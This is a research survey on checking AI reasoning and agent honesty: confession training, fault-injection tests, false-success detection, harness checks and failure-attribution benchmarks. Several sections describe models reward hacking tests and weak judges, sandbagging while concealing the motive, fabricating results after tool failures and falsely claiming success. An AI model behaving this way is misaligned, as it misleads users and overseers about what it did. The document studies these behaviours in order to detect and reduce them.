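*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies software checks to logic, science and general knowledge as well as maths. A language model translates each step of a trace into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A solver then checks that the facts and constraints so far can all be true together, and that the new claim follows from what came before. For the second check, the solver looks for a case in which the earlier facts hold but the claim is false. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample that a reviewer can inspect.

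If SymDiag received the trace about Janet's eggs, the result would depend on how the model translated the second equation. If the translation were "45 eggs remain after breakfast", the solver would reject the step, because the question implies that 13 remain, and could give 13 as the counterexample. If the translation were only "48 − 3 = 45", the step would pass. The trace has no label for the 48, so the model would have to guess what it stands for.

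A translation error can also make sound reasoning look wrong. To reduce this risk, SymDiag produces two translations of each trace, one fairly literal and one that tries to state hidden assumptions. An auditing stage compares them and tries small rewrites. If an apparent error disappears after a rewrite, the auditing stage attributes the error to the translation. However, the same kind of model writes both translations, so they may agree because they share a misreading.

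Repeated auditing reduced translation errors from 20.1 per cent to almost zero, but for this figure Cui and colleagues counted only syntax errors in the Prolog code. They would not have counted a program that runs but misstates the original sentence. Hegde's simpler translation has similar problems. If a model writes "12 × 4 = 46 … no, 48", the software counts a false equation even though the model corrected it.

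Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 human-checked traces from eight datasets. It scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and did better than LLM judges and models that give a trace a single score. Removing the solver's step-by-step checks lowered the score most, which suggests that the solver contributed something that another language model's judgment would not. Each dataset supplied only 30 traces, so SymDiag's ranking on any one subject is uncertain.

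Cui and colleagues label a trace faithful if its answer is correct and its steps contain no verifiable defect. SymDiag therefore tests whether the reasoning in a trace is sound, but not whether the model used it to reach the answer.

### Training a model to confess

A model might be able to report some faults that a checker would struggle to find. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to do this. After giving its main answer, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

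A separate model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. Suppose the model being trained earns full marks on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. If it then admits this, it keeps the marks and earns a further reward for the confession. If developers used confessions to penalise the answers they describe, the model would again have a reason to hide its faults.

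OpenAI tested the model on tasks that it had not met in training and that were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged across these tests, the probability that it broke an instruction and failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. This appears to be a share of all responses rather than of failures. In that case, the model would have failed to confess about 9 per cent of its failures if it misbehaved half the time, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved one time in ten.

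According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is consistent with the training, which relies on the model describing what it knows it did, and a model that misunderstood an instruction has nothing to knowingly conceal. The tests were designed to provoke bad answers, not to give the model a reason to lie about them afterwards, so the method might work less well on a model that tries to conceal what it did.

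In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of confession training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective and less likely to write that it was unsure. Its confessions changed little when it had behaved well. The change helps reviewers, but a model that firmly admits what it previously doubted may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

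Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The prompt warned that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 per cent. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. Even so, a reviewer who read such a confession would not learn why the answers were wrong, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

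Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor meant to detect influences such as hints. In many cases the monitor did worse with a confession than with the reasoning trace, though sometimes a confession helped. The researchers note that these tests suit confessions poorly, because following a hint is not necessarily wrongdoing. Confessions still work when the model writes no trace, so they might remain useful if traces become unreadable.

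In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to call a reporting tool while they were covertly misbehaving. The training greatly reduced undetected attacks, but prompts that presented the misbehaviour as legitimate weakened the effect.

### Whether an admission is easier to check

The case for confessions is that a judge can check an admitted fault more easily than it can check that an answer has no faults, because it only has to look where the model points. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can therefore be the easiest way to earn the reward, even if the judge is unreliable. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, for example, the model does better by confessing as long as the judge would accept a true admission more than half the time.

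OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge grade both the main answer and the confession. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was poor at counting, and the model learned to fool it by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted almost every failure.

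The model's confessions were also accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it was not simply confessing to everything. The experiment is good evidence for the asymmetry in a case where the fault is easy to point to and the model has good reason to suspect it. For example, in its trace for the letter, the model wrote that its word counts might not be exact.

The argument is weaker when the model is unsure. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of true admissions, 20 per cent of false admissions, 95 per cent of true denials and 50 per cent of false denials. These figures are invented. If the model thinks it has failed with probability *q*, admitting a failure earns more on average when

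0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 0.5*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above about 0.65. A model that thinks it is as likely as not to have failed does better to deny it, even though the judge accepts true admissions far more readily than false denials. OpenAI's format softens this problem by giving the model a place to list its doubts, provided that the judge rewards it for doing so.

Some admissions are also hard to check. A judge can count the words in a sentence, but it cannot tell whether a model gave wrong answers on purpose. The asymmetry is strongest for faults that leave visible evidence, and another program could often find those faults too. It helps less with motives, which reviewers may most want the model to disclose.

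It does not help with failures the model does not know about. On day two, the invoice agent could honestly confess that its task was to total the March invoices, that it added every row it received, and that it had no doubts. A judge that checked the addition would accept this. The 140 missing rows would be noticed only if the agent thought to mention that it had not confirmed how many rows there should be. By day five it would have even less reason to mention this, because its note describes the total as checked.

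## Fault-injection tests of what agents report after an error

A model cannot report a fault it has not noticed, such as the 140 rows missing from the invoice agent's table. Fault injection tests how agents handle such faults. The experimenter breaks a tool in a known way, lets the agent continue, and compares its final report with the correct answer. The agent may recover by retrying or using another method, report that it has no answer, or state a wrong result as fact.

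### How often agents recover

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases, web requests and a command shell. Each task had a known answer that the agent could still reach another way if the first tool failed. The researchers injected nine faults, including timeouts, locked databases, refused permissions and partial data, where a tool returns some of the data with no sign that the rest is missing.

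The researchers counted an answer as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The table covers 2,100 runs with faults.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
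| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Haiku and DeepSeek recovered about equally often, but when Haiku failed, it fabricated an answer about half the time, compared with one time in six for DeepSeek. The small Llama model failed far more often than Haiku, but its failures were more legible because it fabricated an answer in about a third of them.

The label "fabricated" includes some wrong answers in which the agent invented nothing. In one such run, an agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the answer was 48,750. A truncated read had returned only half of the rows, and the agent added those up correctly, much as the invoice agent did.

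The faults did not cause every wrong answer, because agents also make mistakes when their tools work. Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, removing a tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, which fell to 39.9 per cent. Anyone who expected each faulted run to match a single clean run would have attributed ordinary variation to the other faults.

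### Grading answers and grading behaviour

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also tried having LLM judges sort runs by behaviour, such as getting stuck in a retry loop, drifting from the task or fabricating an answer. On 216 runs, two judges chose the same behaviour 67 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

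Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each assigned its labels at random, in the proportions it actually used. Here kappa was 0.58 out of a possible 1, which implies chance agreement of about 21 per cent, since (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.58. When the same judges checked the final answers from those runs against the known answers, they agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time, and kappa was 0.91.

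A single run can include a retry loop, a drift and a fabrication, so a judge of behaviour has to decide which matters most. Comparing an answer with a known value leaves less room for interpretation. Kraishan had a similar problem when comparing a judge's labels with a person's. The two agreed less on whether an agent had acknowledged an anomaly or explained it away (kappa 0.47) than on whether it had treated the result as a problem (kappa 0.69).

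High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. Both Carnegie Mellon judges, for example, were Claude models and could make the same mistakes.

### When agents accept bad data

Partial data led to more fabrication than any other fault in the Carnegie Mellon tests, at 38.3 per cent of runs. Refused permission led to honest failure in 78.1 per cent of runs and fabrication in 15.3 per cent. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. In some of these, the tool had returned only one row, so there was nothing to cut.

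When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. The researchers use the term "silent ingestion" for this pattern, in which the agent accepts the data as soon as it arrives and bases its answer on it.

To test whether the content of the tool's response caused the fabrication, one experiment broke the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent after a valid but empty result, and 16.0 per cent after an explicit refusal.

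Other studies find that agents handle visible errors much better than hidden ones. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed about 92 per cent of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but 48 per cent of those in which it returned bad data. Kraishan found that agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an explicit error and 58.8 per cent of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 per cent of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms that coincided with a fault.

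In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested a single lookup. A model had to call a tool for a value, such as an account balance, but the tool never returned a usable one. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value or gave a false excuse for withholding it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was never dishonest when the tool's response had an error status, but it was dishonest 45.3 per cent of the time when the response had a success status and the value read "[REDACTED]".

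The Carnegie Mellon agents sometimes fabricated information even after explicit errors. They used different models, and their tasks had several steps and alternative sources, which gave them more chances to go wrong after noticing the error.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Removing the reasoning trace raised fabrication in the Carnegie Mellon tests from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, although the share of correct answers hardly changed. But the reasoning models in Kraishan's study detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. These results may be compatible, because the first experiment changes how one model works and the second compares models with different training. Kraishan also counts a fault as detected only if the agent mentions it, so some faults counted as missed may have been detected.

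Telling agents to be careful did little about hidden faults. When told to check each result, the two models that Kraishan tested still detected about 60 per cent of wrong values. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, telling agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication overall, but when they received partial data, the rate went from 38 to 40 per cent.

An agent may also have had no way of knowing that the data was wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recorded when evidence against an injected fault reached the agent. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs. The other 27 show that the fault spread, but not that the agent ignored evidence it already had.

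He et al. require the evidence to be enough to contradict the false information. The €68,900 in bank payments would not meet this requirement, because an overpayment would explain it as well as a truncated table would.

### A second model reading along

The Carnegie Mellon researchers next added a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the agents. After an error appears, the monitor reviews every step and can send the agent instructions. When the agent submits an answer, software looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The monitor then judges only whether the agent answered the right question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

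An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The final version raised correct recovery from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Some of this gain may come from a stronger model's advice. Haiku, already one of the better agents, fabricated less but gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers.

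When the data was partial, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, because no error appeared to trigger it. Recomputing the answer does not help either, because the software adds up the same incomplete rows.

### Checks in the harness

Because a truncated table looks complete, Dip and colleagues have the harness send extra queries and test whether the counts add up. Adding a condition to a query should split the matching records into those that meet the condition and those that do not:

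N(earlier conditions and new one) + N(earlier conditions but not new one) = N(earlier conditions).

Suppose the invoice database also capped its counts at 200, so that requesting the number of March invoices would not expose the gap. The harness could request separate counts of the March invoices for more than €200 and the rest. If the database returned 150 and 190, their total of 340 would contradict the count of 200. This check would miss a fault that left the same 140 invoices out of every query, because the counts would still add up.

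Dip and colleagues asked seven open models to count records in a catalogue whose server silently ignored conditions, capped totals or otherwise mishandled queries. They compared several responses to a failed check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Harness warns, and agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
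| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone did little because the agents usually reported the suspect count anyway, sometimes mentioning the warning. Also allowing them to abstain helped some models much more than others, and the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across models. When abstaining was allowed but there was no check, 73.3 per cent of answers were wrong, since the agents had no reason to suspect the count.

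Sethi and colleagues found that a similar prompt worked well without extra evidence when the bad tool outputs were visibly unusable. The model had to write a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED before it answered, and dishonest responses fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. Every tool in their benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The line therefore also needs testing with tools that work.

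When a result fails a check, the final version of Dip and colleagues' harness allows one retry. If the retry also fails a rule that any correct service must obey, like the one for counts, the harness withholds the value. If it fails a pattern learned from past responses, the harness normally shows the value with a warning, because the pattern might itself be wrong. The harness estimates a learned pattern's false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of sound responses that fitted the pattern, and withholds the value only if the estimate is 1 per cent or less. That requires at least 98 sound responses, which no pattern in the experiments had.

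The harness also rejects a final count that has not passed the check. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

This design avoids wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. With a fault present, correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. An alternative that recomputed the count by another route got 57.3 per cent right on the faults it was designed for. But on 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, it produced 49 wrong counts that it marked as verified, which a user would have less reason to question than ordinary wrong answers. Withholding also worked less well on the new faults, reducing wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent.

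### How many alarms are right

In another version of the experiment, an LLM judge saw the results of the extra queries and decided whether to flag each run. It flagged 82.4 per cent of runs with a fault and 13.9 per cent of clean runs. How far a user could trust a flag depends on how common faults are.

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 runs contain a fault. The judge would flag about 41 of them, along with 132 of the 950 clean runs, so only 41 of its 173 alarms would be right. Using the rates directly,

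P(fault | flag) = (0.824 × 0.05) / (0.824 × 0.05 + 0.139 × 0.95) ≈ 0.24.

If half the runs contained a fault, about 86 per cent of alarms would be right. A test with equal numbers of faulted and clean runs would therefore make the judge look far more dependable than it would be for this company.

Reviewers could still use the judge's flags to decide what to check first, since only about 1 per cent of the unflagged runs would contain a fault. But if the harness withheld every flagged result, it would withhold 132 sound results along with 41 bad ones. The count rule avoids most of these false alarms, because the numbers always add up if the service applies its conditions correctly, no values are missing and the data does not change between queries.

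### Claims of success

Agents can also report false success when every tool works. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examines 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36 per cent ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action. The share was between 45 and 48 per cent for airline and retail tasks but 3 per cent for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. That may explain the difference, though telecom tasks differ in other ways.

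In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents record whether they succeeded. They recorded success in 75.8 per cent of 1,879 failed runs, excluding runs with no recorded status and agent designs that always recorded success. The models, which included GPT-4o, were old.

Newer models still sometimes claim success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, GPT-6 Astra did so in 15.0 per cent of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2 per cent. The samples are small, because each model made only 75 attempts, of which GPT-6 Astra falsely reported about 3 of 20 failures as successes and Claude Opus 5 about 13 of 38.

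LLM judges were poor at spotting false success in tau2-bench. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Three of the judges rated failed runs as more complete when the runs contained confident phrases such as "has been successfully cancelled", which would also mislead a customer.

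Confident wording is probably only part of the problem. Hiding the agent's final message gave the best score, 0.64, which is still not much better than guessing. The judges could read the conversation and tool results but could not query the database.

The paper also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the test compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted. Since the agent had not completed the task in either group, a perfect judge would have rated both groups the same and scored 0.5.

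A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. False successes made up about 7 per cent of the runs it judged. When it flagged 10 per cent of runs, it found 72 per cent of the false successes, and half its alarms were right. If false successes made up only 1 per cent of runs, about 12 per cent of its alarms would be right at the same threshold. It also lost much of its accuracy when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would have to label its own examples.

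### What injected faults leave out

The overall rates in these studies depend on the experimenters' choice of faults. The Carnegie Mellon agents fabricated in 38.3 per cent of runs with partial data but 6.1 per cent of runs with a locked database. If nine in ten of a company's faults were locked databases and the rest partial data, those rates would average 9.3 per cent, or 35.1 per cent if the proportions were reversed. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research services fail silently on at least one plausible mistake in a query, but that count doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

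Each of these tests also covers only a single task, so it would record the wrong total on day two but not how the note led to a false credit on day five.

Most fault-injection tests alter what a tool returns and leave the systems behind it working normally. In real use, a connection may drop just after an agent sends a payment. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it assumes the payment went through, the supplier may never be paid. Xu (2026) tested this kind of fault in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using a controlled system and actions that models had proposed earlier. In 200 cases where a crash or a repeated request could duplicate an action, simple harnesses repeated it 117 times. A harness that kept a lasting record of its actions and gave each one an identifier, so that the receiving system could recognise repeats, never did.

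When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system after a crash, the harness still repeated no actions, but in all 100 cases where the crash followed the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. After such a crash, an agent using this harness to pay a supplier would not pay twice, but it could not truthfully report whether it had paid.

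## Labelled records of failed runs and the search for the decisive step

In a fault-injection test, the experimenter knows where the run went wrong because they broke something there. When an agent fails in ordinary use, someone has to work this out from the record of the run. Researchers call this failure attribution. A method has to identify the decisive step and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible for it. Step-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method identifies the labelled step, and agent-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled agent.

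### A ten-step failure

In an invented run, three agents have to pay a supplier's open invoices, which are for €4,000, €2,500 and £3,000.

1. The planner asks the reader for the open invoices.
2. The reader fetches them from the database.
3. The reader gives the total as €9,500, mistaking the pounds for euros.
4. The planner asks the payer whether the company's account holds enough money.
5. The payer checks and confirms that it does.
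6. The planner asks the reader for the supplier's bank details.
7. The reader supplies them.
8. The planner tells the payer to send €9,500.
9. The payer tries, and the supplier's portal rejects the payment because it is less than the balance due.
10. The planner reports that the payment failed.

The only error message appears at step 9, but the payer followed its instructions, and retrying would fail in the same way. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as a decisive error if the run would succeed after replacing that action with a feasible correction, keeping everything before it, and rerunning the system from there. The decisive step is the earliest such error. Correcting the amount at either step 3 or step 8 would make the payment succeed, so the decisive step is step 3 and the responsible agent is the reader. A method that picked step 7 would identify the right agent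 but the wrong step.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. The 126 "algorithm-generated" runs come from teams of agents that software assembled for the task, and they have at most ten steps. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a system whose agents have fixed roles, and they average 52 steps and can reach 130.

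The early methods prompted a language model to find the decisive step. One gave the model the whole log at once, another went through the log step by step, and a third used binary search. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues reran all three with GPT-4o in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). The methods identified the exact step in 15 to 22 per cent of algorithm-generated runs and 5 to 14 per cent of hand-crafted ones. In tests by Jin and colleagues, random guessing scored about 16 and 6 per cent, respectively.

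### Searching backwards through the dependencies

Once an agent has made a mistake, its later steps often look worse than the mistake itself. For example, a plausible but wrong tool argument may cause error messages and failed retries. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination, and it leads methods that judge each step separately to place the error too late. Many recent methods therefore work out which steps depend on which, then search backwards from the failure.

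Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, describe one such method, DeFA:

1. Link steps that belong together under the system's own conventions, such as a tool request and its result. A language model infers these conventions from the log, and an ordinary program applies them.
2. Have the model add a link wherever a later step uses earlier content, such as a calculation that uses a retrieved figure.
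3. Have the model list every step that may conflict with the task's requirements.
4. Trace each suspect step back to its sources and forward to its effects.
5. For each plausible culprit, have the model judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and would have turned the failure into a success. Choose the step that best explains the failure.

If the log is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

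In the payment run, the rejected payment at step 9 depends on the instruction at step 8, which depends on the total at step 3, which depends on the invoices fetched at step 2. The invoices are correct, so the error began at step 3. Deng and colleagues give a real example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out the tenth film and included the one just below it, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA traced the chain and identified step 16, which matched the label.

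*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds labels to the links. If a step merely follows up on a corrupted one, the method moves the blame back to the earlier step. If a step introduces a new deviation, it remains a candidate for the decisive step. The method drops candidates whose effects a later step corrected or whose output no later step used. It also has a model write down how the task should be done before it sees the intermediate steps, because a run built on an early mistake can be internally consistent, as the payment run is from step 4 onwards.

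There is good evidence that the links help. When Deng and colleagues tested the model that makes the final choice on Who&When, its accuracy was 52.7 per cent when it was given the links between candidate steps and 40.2 per cent when it was given the same candidates without them. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2 per cent of runs. DeFA therefore failed to include the labelled step in about 17 per cent of runs, and included it but chose another in about 30 per cent.

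They also tested whether the diagnoses were useful for repair by putting DeFA into a system that studies an agent's past runs and rewrites the agent's instructions. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's original failure analysis. A six-point gain on 100 tasks could be chance, but accuracy rose in all four combinations of model and starting instructions.

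### Learning to recognise the faulty step

Other methods try to find the faulty step using the activations of a model that reads the log. Jin and colleagues trained a small network, ReCast, on activations from Qwen3.5-27B as it read 1,496 failed runs with labelled steps and 1,044 successful ones. ReCast compares each step with the average step in the successful runs and ranks the steps by how likely they are to be the decisive one.

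Labelling steps is expensive, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed a method, SOAP, that learns from failed runs without step labels. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in a model's activations across many runs mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of these patterns and gives a step a high score, *S*, if it fits them poorly. To counter downstream contamination, it then passes some of the score back to earlier steps:

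new score of step *i* = *S*(*i*) + γ*B*(*i*).

Here *B*(*i*) is the average score of the later steps, each weighted by the model's attention from that step to step *i*, and γ sets how much of *B*(*i*) to add.

Suppose the scores *S* in the payment run are 3 for the wrong total at step 3, 2 for the instruction at step 8, 4 for the rejected payment at step 9 and 1 for the final report. Before the adjustment, SOAP would choose step 9. If steps 8 and 9 draw equally on step 3, then *B*(3) = (2 + 4)/2 = 3, and with γ = 0.6 the new score of step 3 is 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8. Only the final report draws on step 9, so its new score is 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, and SOAP now chooses step 3.

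On algorithm-generated runs, this adjustment raised step accuracy from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent, while simply favouring earlier steps raised it only to 40.7. On hand-crafted runs the adjustment added about one percentage point, so it did little for the long logs that are hardest to read. SOAP still needs some labels, because the researchers used a separate set of labelled runs to choose the band, γ and other settings.

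*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the faulty step can be identified from a model's activations even when the model's answer does not identify it. The study used linear probes, simple classifiers that score each step from a weighted sum of its activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6 per cent of algorithm-generated runs, against 14.3 per cent for the best of three prompting methods. On hand-crafted runs the figures were 28.6 and 7.1 per cent. Probes beat prompting for all seven models tested, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

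Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the answer but do not express it. However, unlike a prompted model, a probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned what faulty steps usually look like. In algorithm-generated runs, for instance, the decisive step is on average the fourth of about nine, and a probe might rely on position alone. A classifier given only each step's position and the agent's name would be a useful comparison. Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate probe at each of two points in every layer and do not explain how they chose which to report. With test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, choosing the best of dozens of probes could raise the scores considerably.

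Their second experiment is more persuasive because it changes what the model answers. They used labelled runs to find attention heads, small components of the model, that tend to focus on the faulty step. They then fed the step those heads focused on into other heads that influence the model's answer. This "grafting" gave higher step accuracy than any of the prompting methods in all 14 combinations of model and run type. This result shows that the model's attention contains a usable signal, though that signal could also depend partly on position.

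### Scores in late 2026

The table gives exact step accuracy on Who&When.

| Method | Model that reads the log | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5; DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Direct prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
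| Direct prompting | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The rows come from different papers with different test sets, so small differences between them mean little. The last two rows are from Zheng and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.8's 39.3 per cent is 11 of 28 runs. Even so, recent general models with a plain prompt seem to do about as well as specialised methods built on smaller or older models. Every method does worse on hand-crafted runs, probably in large part because they are longer. DeFA, tested on both groups together, found the exact step in only 17.2 per cent of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

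Methods score higher when an answer that is a few steps off still counts as correct. Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with whole-log prompting, using the model GLM-5.2 for both. They also used Who&When Pro, a larger 2026 successor to Who&When that draws on controlled error injection.

| Allowed distance from the labelled step | Who&When, whole log | Who&When, DeFA | Pro, whole log | Pro, DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
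| None | 17.9% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| 1 step | 46.7% | 57.1% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 steps | 68.5% | 71.7% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

On Who&When, accepting answers one step away from the correct one more than doubles the score of whole-log prompting. The model must often pick a neighbouring step, perhaps because it miscounts. Part of DeFA's large lead in exact accuracy may therefore come from numbering steps correctly. With a tolerance of three steps, the lead almost disappears, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole-log prompting is ahead by 72.8 to 69.0 per cent. DeFA still identifies the right agent more often (72.3 to 62.5 per cent with GLM-5.2).

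A three-step tolerance is also very generous for short runs, and about two thirds of the runs in Who&When have ten steps or fewer. Someone who always answered "step 4" would count as correct whenever the labelled step was among the first seven. But getting within three steps would save a reviewer most of the work on a 130-step log.

The high scores on Pro also need careful interpretation. Jin and colleagues report 91.4 per cent for ReCast, but they trained it on other runs from Pro, and random guessing scored 25.7 per cent on the same test. A rival method, ASCon, scored 82.7 per cent on Pro after training on Pro, but 26.3 per cent on Who&When's algorithm-generated runs after training on the ReCast data. Some of what these methods learn may therefore be specific to how a benchmark produces its errors. Scores on Pro are also hard to compare between papers. Whole-log prompting scored about 70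 per cent in Deng and colleagues' tests but 21 to 33 per cent in Jin and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different models and samples, and Deng and colleagues accepted any of several answers for some runs.

A method may also fail because the log leaves out information it needs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When runs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool logs and system settings. An agent that could search these records found the decisive step in 30.3 per cent of runs, but in only about 17 per cent when the researchers withheld the inputs and settings. A developer who wants legible failures can have the harness save everything each agent receives, which requires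 no new attribution method.

Better methods may make up for some of the missing information. SOAP used only the agents' outputs and scored up to 42.6 per cent on one part of TraceElephant. The best method that Chen and colleagues tested on that part scored 32.9 per cent with the full record. But SOAP's score covers only half of those runs, because its researchers used the rest for reference and tuning.

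### Signs of failure within one reasoning trace

A single reasoning trace can also go wrong without containing an obviously false sentence. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) find the signal of failure in the order and repetition of the steps, not their content. They gave five models logic puzzles where the models had to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Software labelled each sentence by its role, such as planning, trying an assignment, checking it or backtracking.

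On 105 satisfiable puzzles that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right under the same prompt, Llama3-8B's traces were less than half as long as Qwen3-14B's. They were also more repetitive, and a larger share of their sentences involved checking, but about as many of the puzzle's conditions appeared in them. Some of this reflects the models' different styles. Llama3-8B's wrong traces were longer than correct traces from Llama3-70B and only slightly more repetitive.

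A detector based on such features flagged 80.2 per cent of Llama3-8B's wrong traces, a median of 23 sentences before the answer. It flagged 78.2 per cent for OLMo2-13B but 35.7 per cent for Llama3-70B. Sourav and Balwani do not give false-alarm rates, and a detector that flagged every trace would score 100 per cent, so it is unclear how useful the warnings would be.

When a puzzle had no solution, the models often claimed that it did. Their traces kept testing assignments instead of showing that every assignment led to a contradiction, as they needed to. The features separated these traces from correct ones fairly well once the trace was complete, but were close to chance before the answer, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

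The diagnosis suggested a remedy. Sourav and Balwani told Llama3-70B to split each puzzle into cases, look for contradictions and claim a solution only after checking a full assignment. Its accuracy rose from 13.3 to 85.0 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent with a general request to try again. But none of these puzzles had a solution, so a prompt that only made the model more reluctant to claim one would also have raised its score. Running the same prompt on puzzles that have solutions would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

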